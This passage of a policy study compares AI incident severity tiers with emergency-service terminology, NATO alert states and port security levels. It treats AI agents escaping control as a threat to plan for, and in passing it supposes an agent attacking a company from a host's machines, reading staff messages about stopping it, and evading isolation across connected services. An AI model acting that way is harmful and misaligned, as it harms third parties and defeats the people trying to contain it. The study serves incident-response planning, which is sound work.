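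The full study argues that definitions must come before triggers, or the rules will look complete but be impossible to use. This is persuasive for psychological harm, where developers don't yet measure the same thing, but less so for leaked weights or lost control, where a developer can act on what it observes in its own systems. The study recommends interim triggers of this sort, so governments and companies needn't settle every definition before they agree on some triggers.

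### Harm that stays under every threshold

If 30 separate failures of the same AI system each injure two people, 60 people are injured in total, but a rule that counts only single incidents with more than 50 victims does not apply to any of them. The Gomez procedure handles such cases by grouping incidents with a common cause and grading their total harm.

Incidents are grouped over about 30 days if they share a technical component, such as the same model, and over about 60 days if they involve similar uses of different systems. The period is about 90 days when different models develop the same harmful behavior, because reports from unrelated companies take longer to accumulate. EU rules for banks already group related computer failures over six months. A single company can reliably check only for shared technical components, so the other two kinds of grouping would need a central body with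 access to several companies' reports.

Grouping incidents doesn't help when harm is spread across categories. The chatbot case scored 3 for several kinds of harm, and the procedure has no way to combine them. The scale also doesn't raise a grade when the victims are children. Gomez and colleagues conclude that the severity question barely works for manipulation and psychological harm. They report that both incidents of that kind escalated anyway because they crossed borders, so later questions made up for the weak severity question.

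### The severity scale and its machine grader

The severity grades come from the MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which charts the cases in the AI Incident Database. Each incident is graded separately on ten kinds of harm, from 1 (negligible) through minor, substantial and severe to 5 (catastrophic). Five kinds are mostly tangible: injuries, lost money, and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. The other five are abusive or malicious content, discrimination, violations of people's rights, harm to democracy and invasions of privacy. The categories come from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the tracker adds measurable criteria for the levels.

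The tool in Mylius's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025) assigns the grades by sending each incident to a language model, Claude Sonnet, twice. On the first pass, the model summarizes the news reports and lists the harms. On the second, it grades those harms without seeing the original reports, because commentary in the articles had led to wrong grades. The tool also records a short reason and a confidence rating for each decision, so a person can trace mistakes.

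Mylius's spot checks suggested that around 20% of incidents were graded 1 or 2 points away from the grade a human evaluator would give. A few were much further off, sometimes because the original reports were thin or contradictory. Disagreements were more common for qualitative harms, such as those to rights, than for countable harms. He calls the investigation preliminary, and it describes the grader as of April 2025, so the current version may do better.

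A one-point disagreement is harmless between levels 1 and 2, but between levels 3 and 4 it decides whether an incident escalates. The 20% figure covers the whole scale, so we can't tell from it how often disagreements fall at that boundary. We also can't tell from it how often two people would disagree. If two experts differed on 20% of incidents, the tool would be doing about as well as a person could.

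Even 80% agreement can be partly due to chance. Suppose two graders each label 80% of incidents "low" and the rest "high" at random. They would both choose "low" 64% of the time and "high" 4% of the time, agreeing on 68% of incidents. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. For 80% observed agreement, it would be (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. Neither Mylius nor the Gomez team reports a chance-corrected figure. Anyone proposing a shared scale could produce one cheaply by giving the same 50 case files to several assessors from different organizations.

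The levels are also not equivalent across categories, as Mylius points out, so a level 4 for privacy may be less severe than a level 4 for physical harm. The Gomez procedure still escalates at level 4 in any category. It also applies the scale during an emergency, while the tracker grades incidents after journalists have written about them. Some of the worst disagreements came from thin and contradictory reports, which are normal in the first hours of an incident.

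### Exercises with real participants

In a tabletop exercise, the people who would respond to an incident work through an invented one. In June 2024, CISA held the US government's first such exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. According to HSToday's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*, more than 50 experts from agencies and companies spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia, where they practiced sharing information and working together during a cyber incident involving a system that used AI.

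CISA treated the event as preparation for a playbook on responding to AI incidents, not as an experiment. SC Media's *Initial AI cyber tabletop exercise spearheaded by CISA* quotes an official, Clayton Romans, describing it as groundwork for cooperation with the companies. Neither account mentions participants declaring levels on different scales. The exercise is also dated, because few people in 2024 were planning for an AI agent that attacked another company on its own initiative.

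There appear to be no published results from a 2025 or 2026 exercise in which developers, cloud providers and governments worked through the same AI emergency, though they may have held one privately. At NIST's workshop on May 14, 2026, participants discussed tabletop exercises on AI agent failures, as ExecutiveGov reports, and NIST plans to use exercises to find gaps in its guidance. In its slides, NIST invited the breakout groups to "brainstorm what works, what breaks", which is useful but involves no decisions under time pressure.

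Workshop participants also noted that AI systems can behave differently under similar conditions, so investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident afterward, which is a reason to hold exercises. Participants added that isolating one machine may not stop an agent that has access to many connected services. A drill would show whether a cloud provider and a developer each believed the other was cutting off that access.

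The October practices recommend drills, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. But a company that drills alone uses only its own scale, so it never encounters conflicts with other organizations' scales.

Developers have disclosed little about their own exercises. In October 2026, Axios reported that leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were privately working through what would follow a catastrophic incident. Digital Trends' *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident* describes most of the scenarios as large cyberattacks on banking, the internet, electricity or water, caused by escaped agents or people misusing public models. Much of the planning concerned public anger and how to brief Congress before it wrote new laws.

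NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident* reports that OpenAI's spokesperson confirmed only that teams work through a range of scenarios, which the company does not treat as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* focuses more on the rogue agents and compares the planning to the Pentagon's war games. All three articles rely on the same Axios report, so they count as one source. None of them describes who could declare an emergency in the exercises, which tier applied or whether a cloud provider took part. The companies may well practice these things, but their partners can't learn from the results.

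### Conflicting warnings and the people who receive them

The desk tests and exercises don't cover what a person does after receiving two warnings at different levels about the same danger. Weather researchers have studied this among the public, who may get one warning from a national service and a different one from a private forecaster. In 2019, Weyrich, Scolobig and Patt published a study of how such inconsistency affects people's opinion of the warnings and what they intend to do.

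Inconsistent levels may affect duty staff at a cloud provider or government agency differently from the public. Someone deciding whether to cancel a trip can ignore two conflicting forecasts, but an on-call engineer has a manual and often a duty to act on it. The main danger for the engineer may be confidently misreading a level rather than losing trust in it. In the invented case of the three Level 3s, the host's engineer trusted the developer completely but still suspended the account because the host's manual said to. Training could make this mistake more likely, since a well-drilled engineer would look up the wrong meaning faster.

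Duty staff could also have an advantage because they can call the sender and ask what a level means, which the public usually can't do. They see many more alerts, which could make them better at judging a conflict or more inclined to dismiss it. Their mistakes are more serious, because wrongly suspending a large customer could end a career and failing to suspend one could let an attack continue. Studies of the public often record what people say they would do, while an agency needs to know what its staff actually do.

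Researchers could run a fairly simple experiment in which all duty staff receive the same escaped-agent scenario and only the message varies. One group would get levels that agree, another would get conflicting levels, and a third would get conflicting levels plus two sentences of plain facts. The researchers would then count wrong actions, calls for clarification and minutes until the first useful restriction. If the third group did as well as the first, a short factual message might provide much of the benefit of a shared scale.

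Finding enough participants would be harder. Suppose 40% of staff took a wrong action when levels conflicted and 20% did when levels matched. By the usual standards (an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm), the study would need about 80 people in each group, or 240 across three groups. Few organizations have that many people on call for AI emergencies. Researchers could use fewer people by giving each one several scenarios with different kinds of message, or they could recruit ordinary cybersecurity staff, who already handle alerts from many senders.

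## Common terminology in incident command

Since the 1970s, American emergency services have standardized their terms for roles, equipment and meeting places so that responders understand them the same way. They have made much less progress on standardizing emergency levels.

### From the 1970 fires to a national system

In September 1970, wildfires overwhelmed California's fire services and killed 16 people. In *The Incident Command System*, Cole (2000), an assistant chief in the state forestry department, puts the loss at 885 homes and describes engines from northern California passing engines from the south on Interstate 5, each bound for a fire hundreds of miles away. One fire drew people and equipment from more than 70 fire departments. Agencies had different names for equipment, incompatible radio frequencies and different "ten-codes", which are numeric codes for common messages, such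 as 10-4 for "message received". The U.S. Forest Service, in *Incident Command System*, lists differing terminology among the problems of the time but considers unclear objectives probably the worst.

In 1971, Congress funded FIRESCOPE, a joint program of the Forest Service, two state agencies and four local fire departments. The partners developed the Incident Command System (ICS), a standard way of organizing the people at an emergency under one command.

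FIRESCOPE's *Some Highlights of the Evolution of the Incident Command System* shows that common terminology took years to establish. The partners formally agreed on it in 1976, and the Los Angeles Fire Department adopted the Incident Command System (ICS) in 1978. In 1982, FIRESCOPE, which had invented ICS, had to revise all its ICS documents to match the terminology of a new national system for fire agencies. The partners also held their first system-wide exercise that year, simulating several major fires at once.

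A presidential directive extended the approach beyond fire services in 2003, and the Department of Homeland Security published the first National Incident Management System (NIMS) in March 2004. NIMS applies to incidents of any cause or size. According to the Federal Emergency Management Agency's (FEMA) *National Incident Management System* (2008), the directive also required a mechanism for continuing oversight, and a permanent office maintains and refines the system. NIMS is still in use, and NSDA's *FEMA Review Council Releases Report* (2026) lists NIMS standards among the things a council reviewing FEMA wanted to preserve.

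### What the shared words cover

FEMA's *NIMS Management Characteristics*, a training lesson, divides the common terminology into functions, resources and facilities.

Functions are the jobs and units in the response. In FIRESCOPE's *Glossary of Terms*, for example, "Chief" is the title for the heads of four sections: operations, planning, logistics, and finance and administration. A fire chief who comes to help does not become a Chief in this sense. Resources are people, teams and equipment, named by type and capability. Facilities are places such as a "camp", which is separate from the main base and where responders can sleep and eat.

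Common terminology does not change any agency's legal powers. When several agencies have authority over an incident, they can form a "unified command" and set objectives together, while each keeps its own authority and accountability. Common names for camps and section chiefs also don't determine when an event becomes an emergency. Of the three parts of a tier, the common terminology rule comes closest to harmonizing labels, but its labels describe people and things rather than degrees of danger.

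### When a tanker is a truck

Some fire crews use "tanker" to mean an aircraft that drops water or fire retardant, while others use it to mean a truck that carries water. A commander who ordered a tanker could therefore get a truck when they wanted an aircraft.

The mistake does more harm than the time lost in correcting it. Suppose a crew is protecting houses on a road with no hydrants and asks the next county for a tanker. If the county sends an aircraft, it can make a drop but can't refill the crew's engines. If a crew on a ridge needs a drop and gets a truck, the truck may not be able to get past the end of the road. In both cases, the dispatcher has sent what "tanker" means locally and believes that help is on the way.

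The FIRESCOPE vocabulary separates the two by calling the truck a "water tender." A name doesn't specify capacity or performance, so the fire services also sort each resource into types with minimum capabilities. NWCG's *Water Tenders*, from the body that sets national wildfire standards, requires a Type 1 support tender to carry at least 4,000 gallons and a Type 3 at least 1,000. An engine pumping 250 gallons a minute would empty the smallest Type 1 in 16 minutes and the smallest Type 3 in four. "Tactical" tenders have their own Type 1, which carries only 2,000 gallons but pumps at three times the pressure, so a request for a Type 1 tender also has to specify support or tactical. Aircraft also have types, and NIFC, the national center for wildfire coordination, lists airtanker type among the factors to consider when ordering one.

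Old usage has been hard to remove. In a post on a firefighters' website, *What do you call them... ICS & NIMS Tanker vs. Tender Definitions*, a fire captain complains that what the two words mean still depends on where you are, and that the online NIMS glossary of the time included neither. A resource list posted on the same site by a writer signing as CBz has the entry "Water Tender, Firefighting (Tanker)". Printing both words is untidy, but probably safer than assuming that everyone has learned the new one.

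### Plain language instead of codes

Police forces began using ten-codes to shorten radio traffic and add some privacy, and each developed its own set. According to ALICE Training's *FEMA Plain Language Guide* (2016), a copy of federal guidance, the code 10-88 can be an officer's call for help in one agency and a message about a phone number in another.

Federal officials told responders to stop using codes and speak plain English, though they could have written a national code table instead. In August 2005, FEMA spokesman Don Jacks explained that an officer should report a bank robbery at First and Main, not "a 10-40 at First and Main". Government Executive's *Local emergency teams resist plain-language radio rules* (2005) describes the dispute that followed. The NIMS office warned that agencies would lose their federal preparedness funding if they continued to resist. Officials wanted agencies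 to eventually drop the codes even in everyday work, and the office argued that responders cannot switch in a disaster to a system they don't normally use.

The International Association of Chiefs of Police accepted plain language for joint operations but not for routine work. Its lawyer, Gene Voegtlin, said that a suspect who overhears and understands a radio message may do something dangerous, and that officers already knew how to switch between codes and plain language.

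The police largely won. FEMA's December 2006 alert, *NIMS and Use of Plain Language*, requires plain language in events and exercises involving several agencies, jurisdictions or disciplines. It strongly encourages plain language elsewhere, but an agency that uses ten-codes in its daily work does not lose funding. The 2009 alert kept the same rule and pointed agencies to a federal guide for making the change in four phases. The IACP also passed a resolution recommending plain English for joint operations. The narrower rule covered the situations in which codes did the most harm, and the main objectors could endorse it.

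### What the grants bought

The 2003 directive made adopting NIMS a condition of federal preparedness funding, with more than $3 billion at stake in the 2006 budget. By November 1, 2005, all 56 states and territories had certified that they complied for that fiscal year, according to the White House.

States certified themselves, and the federal government treated every state that submitted the form as compliant. Officials chose this approach for the first two years so that state and local agencies could get technical help, and they planned to judge performance from fiscal year 2007. The money therefore produced formal adoption very quickly, but the certificates don't show whether crews changed how they worked.

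After the April 2015 unrest in Baltimore, a Johns Hopkins University review found deficiencies in the city's ICS training and its use of ICS. Domestic Preparedness, which reports the review, describes a wider problem in which agencies pay more attention to the federal requirement to adopt NIMS than to whether people can do their jobs under it.

California tried to standardize its evacuation terms without a comparable penalty. After the fires of 2017 and 2018, the state's Office of Emergency Services concluded that inconsistent terms had confused the public. Los Angeles Times' *New emergency evacuation guidelines won't include mandatory or voluntary labels* (2020) reports that the office asked local governments to replace "voluntary" and "mandatory" evacuations with "warnings" and "orders". An order means people must leave immediately. The state can't enforce the terms, and Yuba County was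 still adopting them in 2024, almost four years later (NSPR, 2024). The change brought the county into line with other local governments, so the recommendation did spread, though slowly.

### The levels still don't match

Agencies that share these terms still number their alert states differently. An emergency operations center (EOC) is the room from which a city or state supports responders in the field. In FEMA's *EOC Activation Levels*, Level 3 is normal operations, Level 2 is partial activation and Level 1 is full activation.

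Washington State used to assign higher activation levels to more severe emergencies. According to the Washington Emergency Management Division's *State EOC changes way it does activation levels*, the state reversed its numbers to match the national system and dropped a separate top phase for catastrophes. Level 1 now covers everything from a major wildfire to a huge earthquake, so the state gave up the distinction between major emergencies and catastrophes to gain a common scale. At the time of the change, Washington's local centers all used different models. In the Minnesota Department of Public Safety's *Sample EOC Activation Levels*, Level II is a full activation, whereas FEMA's Level 2 is a partial one.

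NIEM, a data format for exchanging emergency information, reverses the NIMS numbering of activation levels. Its *em:IncidentActivationLevelCodeSimpleType* cites the 2017 edition of NIMS as the basis for its codes, but makes Level 1 normal operations and Level 3 full activation. If a programmer copied a center's NIMS level into this format without converting it, a full activation would appear as normal operations.

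American emergency agencies had a common doctrine, a federal office to maintain it and money to reward compliance, yet some still numbered their levels in ascending order and others in descending order. This gives little reason to expect that developers, cloud providers and governments can harmonize AI tiers by agreeing on numbers.

### Whether it works

Practitioners like ICS. Cole surveyed 206 current and former leaders of California's major incident teams, and about 60% replied. They rated 16 features of ICS on a ten-point scale, and the lowest average was 6.23. However, those surveyed were among the system's most experienced users, a few had helped design it, and there was no comparison group. Their opinions are good evidence that experts can use ICS, but the survey can't show how much it helped them. Cole also found that, after 25 years, nobody had comprehensively evaluated the system.

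The weaknesses Cole identified were mainly in working with people who don't use ICS. Police forces had often been reluctant, and private companies could be even harder to include. Newcomers sometimes needed someone to explain ICS terms and working relationships.

Reviews of the Columbine shooting, the September 11 attacks and Hurricane Katrina support the case against codes. According to Government Technology, they all cite poor communication between agencies, mostly because of differing codes. "Mostly" may be too strong, since incompatible radios cause similar failures that plain English wouldn't fix. The reviews also don't measure what happened after agencies changed their language.

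*A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS* (Buck, Trainor and Aguirre, 2006) was more skeptical. It studied nine disasters to which FEMA had sent urban search-and-rescue teams, and concluded that ICS suits a range of response work but works best when its users already form a community and the demands are routine for them. On this view, a shared vocabulary is partly a sign of good coordination, because people who train together and know each other learn the terms and also trust one another. Teaching strangers the terms is the easier part, and it does not create that trust. Two years after NIMS appeared, the paper predicted that making ICS the basis of all disaster management "probably will not succeed as intended".

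Defenders of ICS blame its shortcomings on later revisions. *The evolution of shortcomings in Incident Command System*, published in 2015, traces the system from FIRESCOPE through routine wildfire work to NIMS and argues that successive revisions simplified it until important management functions atrophied. If so, poor results under NIMS would be weak evidence against the original design.

The two explanations are compatible, and both can account for Baltimore. Telling them apart would require comparing groups of strangers trained in the full FIRESCOPE version with groups trained in the simplified one. If the strangers did well with the full version, the critics would have overstated the importance of prior relationships.

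The response to Katrina in Mississippi is the main success in this literature outside firefighting. *Unified Command and the State-Federal Response to Hurricane Katrina in Mississippi* concludes that state and federal officials used unified command successfully there. It gives four considerations for deciding who should belong to a unified command: authority, working in the same place, parity, and common understanding, of which only the last has much to do with terminology.

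### What transfers to AI emergencies

In the invented case of the three Level 3s, "Level 3" worked like 10-88. The developer and the host each had their own definition, and each used it to interpret the other's message. The emergency services' answer suggests that developers and hosts could keep their own scales for internal use and leave the numbers out of calls to each other. The developer's night team might have said: "One of our agents is attacking a medical supplier from your machines. Cut its internet access, but keep the machines running, because we need the logs." An engineer could act on that without knowing the developer's scale.

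The police concern about eavesdropping also applies to AI emergencies, because an agent that has broken into a developer's network may be able to read staff messages about stopping it. Codes would offer little protection, since the manual that explains them may be on the same network. Responders would do better to use a separate channel.

Resource typing would also be useful for AI emergencies. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic both used "pause" for quite different restrictions. An equivalent of the water tender table would define several kinds of pause and set minimum requirements for each, covering which jobs stop, whether running copies of the model shut down, whether logs survive, and who can restart the work. Companies could still choose different pauses, but a host or state agency would know which kind a company meant.

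Common job titles would be even easier to adopt. A host needs to know who at the developer can order a test to stop, and the developer needs to know who at the host controls accounts and network access. States already have an advantage. California's Office of Emergency Services, for example, receives developers' incident reports under SB 53 and was one of FIRESCOPE's original partners. Unified command would also suit the developer, the host and the state, which hold different powers, because each would keep its own.

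Most of the conditions that helped the fire agencies are missing for AI, however. The fire agencies did similar jobs, and crews on both sides of a county line wanted the fire out. A developer and a host have different jobs and may be competitors, which makes them more like the private companies that Cole found hard to include. Federal grants gave emergency agencies a reason to comply, but frontier developers don't depend on preparedness grants, so they would need a different reason to adopt an AI scale.

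Regular practice may be the hardest part of California's system to reproduce. The state's agencies agreed on their terms in 1976 and had used parts of the system on several wildfires by 1978. Developers and hosts can't count on having serious AI incidents that often, but they routinely handle stolen passwords, abusive customers and ordinary break-ins. If they used the same titles, kinds of pause and plain sentences for those as for AI emergencies, their night staff would already know the routine when an intruder turned out to be an AI agent.

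## NATO alert states and port security levels

The agencies that adopted incident command were all in one country, whose government could attach conditions to its grants. Allied countries have no government above them, yet some have shared alert labels for decades while each keeps command of its own forces. NATO lists measures in advance and lets each ally hold some of them back. Seafaring states share three security levels for ships and ports, with a rule for cases where two governments set different levels.

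### NATO's stages in 1962

By 1962, NATO had three alert systems for different kinds of danger. NATO's *Study on Alert Measures in Support of Berlin Contingency Plans* (1962) describes them. NATO military planners wrote the study in case the Soviet Union blocked Western access to Berlin.

| Alert state | Situation | Who could declare it |
|---|---|---|
| Military Vigilance | Delicate international relations | NATO's major commanders, within powers that governments had delegated |
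| Simple Alert | Gradually rising tension | The commanders, after governments approved; in a sudden emergency, on their own within delegated powers |
| Reinforced Alert | Further deterioration | The commanders, after governments approved; if urgent, with the approval of the governments concerned |
| General Alert | The last stage before or during war | Only the North Atlantic Council (the alliance's governing body) or its members acting for their governments |
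| States Orange and Scarlet | Attack with little or no warning | The commanders and their immediate subordinates, within delegated powers |

The allies gave commanders the most freedom over State Scarlet, which might leave only a few minutes to act. Commanders could pass the power to declare it further down the chain of command if the nations concerned had agreed beforehand.

Each of the three formal stages was a set of coded measures. SIK was a recommendation to tighten frontier controls, SOD brought assigned forces to full strength, and SOH moved atomic weapons from storage to the units that would use them. A commander could stop between stages by requesting single measures without declaring the stage they belonged to. For a worsening Berlin crisis, the planners suggested starting with selected Simple Alert measures, then declaring a Simple Alert and adding selected measures from the Reinforced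 stage.

### Reservations

Allies did not have to carry out every measure in a declared stage. A government could enter a "reservation" on a measure, and commanders then had to wait for that government's specific approval.

On October 19, 1962, the North Atlantic Council argued about how much it mattered that governments hadn't fully authorized some alert measures, according to declassified minutes (NATO, 1962). Belgium's representative called the Berlin plans "a false show of firmness" if they depended on such measures, and complained that the alliance had to move "at the pace of the slowest member government". His own government still had 22 reservations on Reinforced Alert measures, down from 33 in July.

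Other allies had reasons that a commander couldn't overcome by argument alone. West Germany was preparing to amend its constitution so that it could carry out certain measures. In Norway, an alert would have meant a widespread call-up, with serious political and economic consequences. In December, NATO (1962) recorded Britain's position that some measures, particularly those bringing forces to full strength, required the government to declare mobilization first, with Parliament's authority.

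The French representative suspected that more of the reservations came from national prestige than from constitutional limits, and he expected governments to delegate their powers when the need arose. General Guerin, who spoke for the military planners, replied that he didn't doubt the allies' will, but that commanders would have to send and decipher 1,222 messages when communications might be overloaded or partly destroyed. If each message took two minutes, ten operators working without a break would need about four hours.

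The planners' study, revised nine days later, recommended that governments lift as many reservations as possible. A government that couldn't lift a reservation should tell the commanders in advance when or under what circumstances it would. It should also set up a way to approve measures quickly, with offices that could work around the clock and tested their procedures often.

A cloud provider could likewise say what evidence it would need before suspending an account and who can make that decision at any hour, even if it will not promise to suspend one whenever a developer declares Level 3.

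### October 1962: Europe below the American level

The United States had its own alert scale, DEFCON, which the National Security Archive's document collection *Alerts, Crises, and DEFCONs* dates to 1959. In January 1960, NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defense command, proposed adopting DEFCON and drew up a table matching its existing alert conditions to the new levels.

| NORAD's existing condition | DEFCON | Name used in exercises |
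|---|---|---|
| Normal readiness | 5 | Fade Out |
| Normal readiness with increased intelligence watch | 4 | Double Take |
| Increased readiness, Conditions 1 Alpha and 2 Bravo | 3 | Round House |
| Increased readiness, Conditions 3 Charlie and 4 Delta | 2 | Fast Pace |
| Maximum readiness (air defense readiness) | 1 | Cocked Pistol |

NORAD's condition numbers rose as the danger increased, while DEFCON numbers fell. The table also left out detail, because an officer who heard "DEFCON 3" couldn't tell whether it corresponded to Alpha or Bravo. The separate exercise names were a sensible precaution, since a drill that used the real label could set off a real response.

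On October 22, 1962, President Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union was installing missiles in Cuba. A list of steps to take before his speech, published by the National Security Archive, includes "DEFCON 3 worldwide" and moving the strategic air forces toward maximum readiness in a way that would not be apparent until after the speech. Washington could not both consult widely and keep the preparations quiet.

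General Lauris Norstad commanded both American and NATO forces in Europe. In *Telegram 221822Z to Supreme Allied Commander, Europe, October 22*, Kennedy told him that he regretted having been unable to enlist the support of NATO governments beforehand, and acknowledged that this created "a difficult situation" for Norstad in both jobs. As American commander, Norstad took orders from Washington, but as NATO commander he normally needed the allies' approval to declare even a Simple Alert.

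Norstad is usually said to have held back from matching DEFCON 3 in Europe, though the evidence for his reasons is stronger than the evidence for the exact order. *Bomber Command and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, an article on Britain's nuclear bombers, reports that Prime Minister Harold Macmillan told him on October 22 that mobilization sometimes caused war, and that Norstad shared his concerns. Macmillan strongly opposed steps in Europe that risked another August 1914, when mobilizations helped turn a crisis into a world war. The article also reports that Macmillan supported American mobilization for an invasion of Cuba, so he did not object to alerts in general.

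Norstad's restraint avoided a provocative step near the Soviet frontier. It also avoided a request for an alert three days after the Council had gone through its reservations, which might have exposed a split. In *Telegram from General Norstad to McGeorge Bundy, October 24*, Norstad reported a strong feeling during his visit to London that nothing must divide the allies, and he thought this feeling was helping to build support for the American action. He didn't mention alert levels, so we can't tell how much his restraint contributed.

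The delay would have left less time to prepare if the crisis had spread to Berlin. The planners warned in their study that many measures took several days to become effective. The Soviet Union did not attack, so nobody found out how much the delay would have mattered.

Some units took precautions without a matching alert level. A cable in the University of Toronto's *October 30 (NATO's Role)* reports that Canada's air division in Europe was continuing its "additional precautions" on October 30. Canada's prime minister refused an alert comparable to DEFCON 3, according to Featherstone (2019), a master's thesis on the Canadian military's part in the crisis. Canadian officers could know what DEFCON 3 meant because Canada belonged to the command that had drawn up the table of equivalent levels, but their government still had to decide whether to adopt a comparable alert.

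### October 1973: an alert without notice

Eleven years later, the United States raised its alert level without telling its allies in advance. Egypt and Syria were at war with Israel, and on October 24, 1973, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev sent a letter that alarmed U.S. officials. In the early hours of October 25, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger and Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, ordered DEFCON 3 to deter a feared Soviet intervention, according to the National Security Archive. The news soon reached the press, and the *New York Times* explained what a DEFCON was.

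In North Atlantic Council meetings that the National Security Archive describes as tense, allies complained to the American ambassador, Donald Rumsfeld, about the lack of notice. Kissinger was angry too, and compared West European governments to "jackals" for not supporting American policy in the war. The alert was only one cause of the quarrel, and a few telephone calls might have reduced the grievance it added.

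Washington acted faster and gave no ally a chance to object. It is less clear whether the alert prevented anything. Radchenko's *Stumbling Toward Armageddon* (2018) attributes the confrontation to bad crisis management rather than a Soviet attempt to subvert American influence. If this is right, the United States may have accepted the diplomatic damage to deter a plan that was less aggressive than it looked. Smithsonian Magazine uses the same alert to illustrate a general trade-off: raising the alert level can warn off an opponent, but frequent or mistaken alerts cause political backlash and exhaust the forces.

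Allies can accept that American forces were free to go to DEFCON 3 on their own and still expect to be notified, which is a much smaller demand than consent. The port security code requires such notice when a government raises the security level of its ships in another country's port.

### From THREATCON to FPCON

NATO handles political and military crises through the NATO Crisis Response System, which replaced its Cold War stages. In outline, the allies agree on measures from a prepared catalogue, and each nation then carries them out with its own forces. NATO also has four security alert states, Alpha to Delta, for terrorism and sabotage against its bases.

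The American armed forces use the same four letters for a similar scale, with a routine state called Normal below Alpha. In June 2001, the Defense Department renamed these levels from THREATCONs, short for "threat conditions", to force protection conditions, or FPCONs. According to *What is a Threatcon?*, which reproduces the announcement, the old name was too similar to "threat level", which intelligence staff used for the presence or potential of terrorism in an area, whereas a THREATCON set the precautions for a base.

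The Federation of American Scientists' *THREATCON System*, a copy of the military's instructions, states that threat information and THREATCONs had no direct correlation. Commanders weighed the information and decided which THREATCON to declare. The new name, Force Protection Condition, moved the emphasis from the danger to the response.

The change was easy to make because the definitions and measures stayed the same, but it did not fully solve the problem. NIWC Atlantic's *Force Protection*, a current US Navy page, still introduces FPCONs as "progressive levels of a terrorist threat system" before explaining that they describe security measures.

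The military's definitions also cover how long a base can sustain the measures. A base must be able to keep up Alpha measures indefinitely and Bravo measures for weeks. Charlie causes hardship if it lasts more than a short period, and Delta normally applies to one location. The AI scales described so far mostly don't specify how long measures can last. A developer that knew a pause was sustainable for only three days could tell its host at the start, and both would know when they needed a better measure.

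Numbering the measures created ambiguity because the same number can mean different things in different lists within the same instructions. Measure 14 in the basic list is to move cars and objects at least 25 meters from buildings, while in the list for ships it is to inspect people and packages before they come aboard. An order to "carry out Measure 14" is safe only if both parties are using the same list.

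The American and NATO scales use the same letters, so a base needs no conversion chart like NORAD's. But only specified American commanders may declare or cancel an FPCON, so an American base and an allied one nearby could be at different levels on the same day.

### Three levels for ships and ports

The port code had to deal with such differences from the start, because a foreign ship in port answers to two governments. The flag state, where the ship is registered, sets a level for the ship, and the port state, the country it is visiting, sets levels for its own ports.

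After the attacks of September 11, 2001, members of the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, wrote the International Ship and Port Facility Security Code. They adopted it in December 2002, and it has applied since July 2004. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 725/2004* (2004) reproduces the code and makes parts of its advisory guidance binding in the European Union. The code covers passenger ships and cargo ships of at least 500 gross tonnage on international voyages, but not warships.

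Level 1 is normal, and its minimum precautions apply at all times. Level 2 is for a heightened risk of a security incident. Level 3 is for a probable or imminent incident, even if nobody can identify the target. When governments choose a level, they consider whether the threat information is credible, corroborated, and specific or imminent, and how serious the consequences could be. They may hire private security organizations for some tasks, such as inspecting a ship's precautions, but they must set the level themselves.

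The rule for different levels fits into one line:

Ship's level in port = the higher of the flag state's level and the port's level

A ship must operate at the higher of the security levels set by its flag state and the port. If the flag state has set level 1 and the port is at level 2, the ship moves up to 2. If the flag state has set level 2 and the port is at level 1, the ship stays at 2 and the port stays at 1, because a flag state can't force a foreign port to change its level.

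### One ship's arrival

Suppose a container ship registered in Panama is sailing from Brazil to Rotterdam. Panama has set security level 1 for the ship, and the Dutch government has set level 2 for the terminal.

1. The ship's security officer contacts the terminal's security officer as early as possible and learns that the terminal is at level 2.
2. At least 24 hours before arrival, the ship sends the Dutch authorities details of its security certificate, its current level, and the levels at which it operated in recent ports. It has to keep such records for its last ten port calls.
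3. Dutch officials check the information. If they have clear grounds to believe that the ship is breaking the rules, they first try to resolve the problem with the ship and Panama. If that fails, they can inspect the ship in Dutch waters, send it to a particular place or deny it entry. They have to warn the master, who can decide not to come.
4. Before entering port, the crew moves to level 2. The extra measures are already in the ship's security plan, which Panama, or an organization acting for it, has approved. The ship confirms to the terminal that it has started them and reports any difficulties.
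5. The Dutch government receives credible information about an imminent attack and raises the terminal to level 3 during unloading. The terminal's officer informs the ship, which must respond without undue delay and follow any instructions that the government issues.
6. The ship leaves. The Dutch level no longer binds it, so it can return to level 1 unless its next port is higher.

If the ship is at a higher level than the port, it tells the Dutch authorities and the terminal without delay. Panama must also inform the Dutch government that it has ordered a higher level for its ships there. The ship's and terminal's security officers then agree on suitable precautions, sometimes in a written Declaration of Security that states who is responsible for each, so that neither assumes the other is guarding the gangway.

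A port state can seriously damage a ship's business, so the code limits its power. Officials may deny entry only if they have clear grounds to believe that the ship is an immediate threat and there is no other suitable way to remove the threat. A ship that they unduly delay is entitled to compensation. IMO guidance also covers compliant ships that still appear to pose an unacceptable risk, so compliance does not guarantee entry.

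The ship's master also keeps some discretion. If a security requirement conflicts with the ship's safety, safety comes first. The master can then take temporary security measures and must immediately inform the flag state and, if appropriate, the port state.

Outsiders can't easily check how well officials and crews follow these rules. The European Commission inspects how member states apply the regulation, but the European Parliament and Council made its inspection reports secret. The code also deliberately covers only prevention, leaving out the response to an attack and the cleanup.

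### How the two systems handle disagreement

| | NATO's formal alerts in 1962 | Port security code |
|---|---|---|
| Who defines the levels | The allies together | Governments, through a treaty conference |
| Who declares a level | Commanders, normally after governments approve; the Council for a General Alert | Each government, for its own ports and for ships under its flag |
| Who must act | Each nation's forces, except on measures its government has reserved | The ship and the port, under plans approved in advance |
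| What happens on disagreement | The reservation stands until the government lifts it | The ship takes the higher level; if it can't, the port may turn it away |

NATO seeks collective agreement, so one hesitant government can slow the others. Under the port code, each government sets its own security level, and the ship and port resolve any difference when the ship arrives. This works because a port's decision places little burden on the ship's flag state, whereas a NATO alert could have called up a country's reservists or moved nuclear weapons onto its soil.

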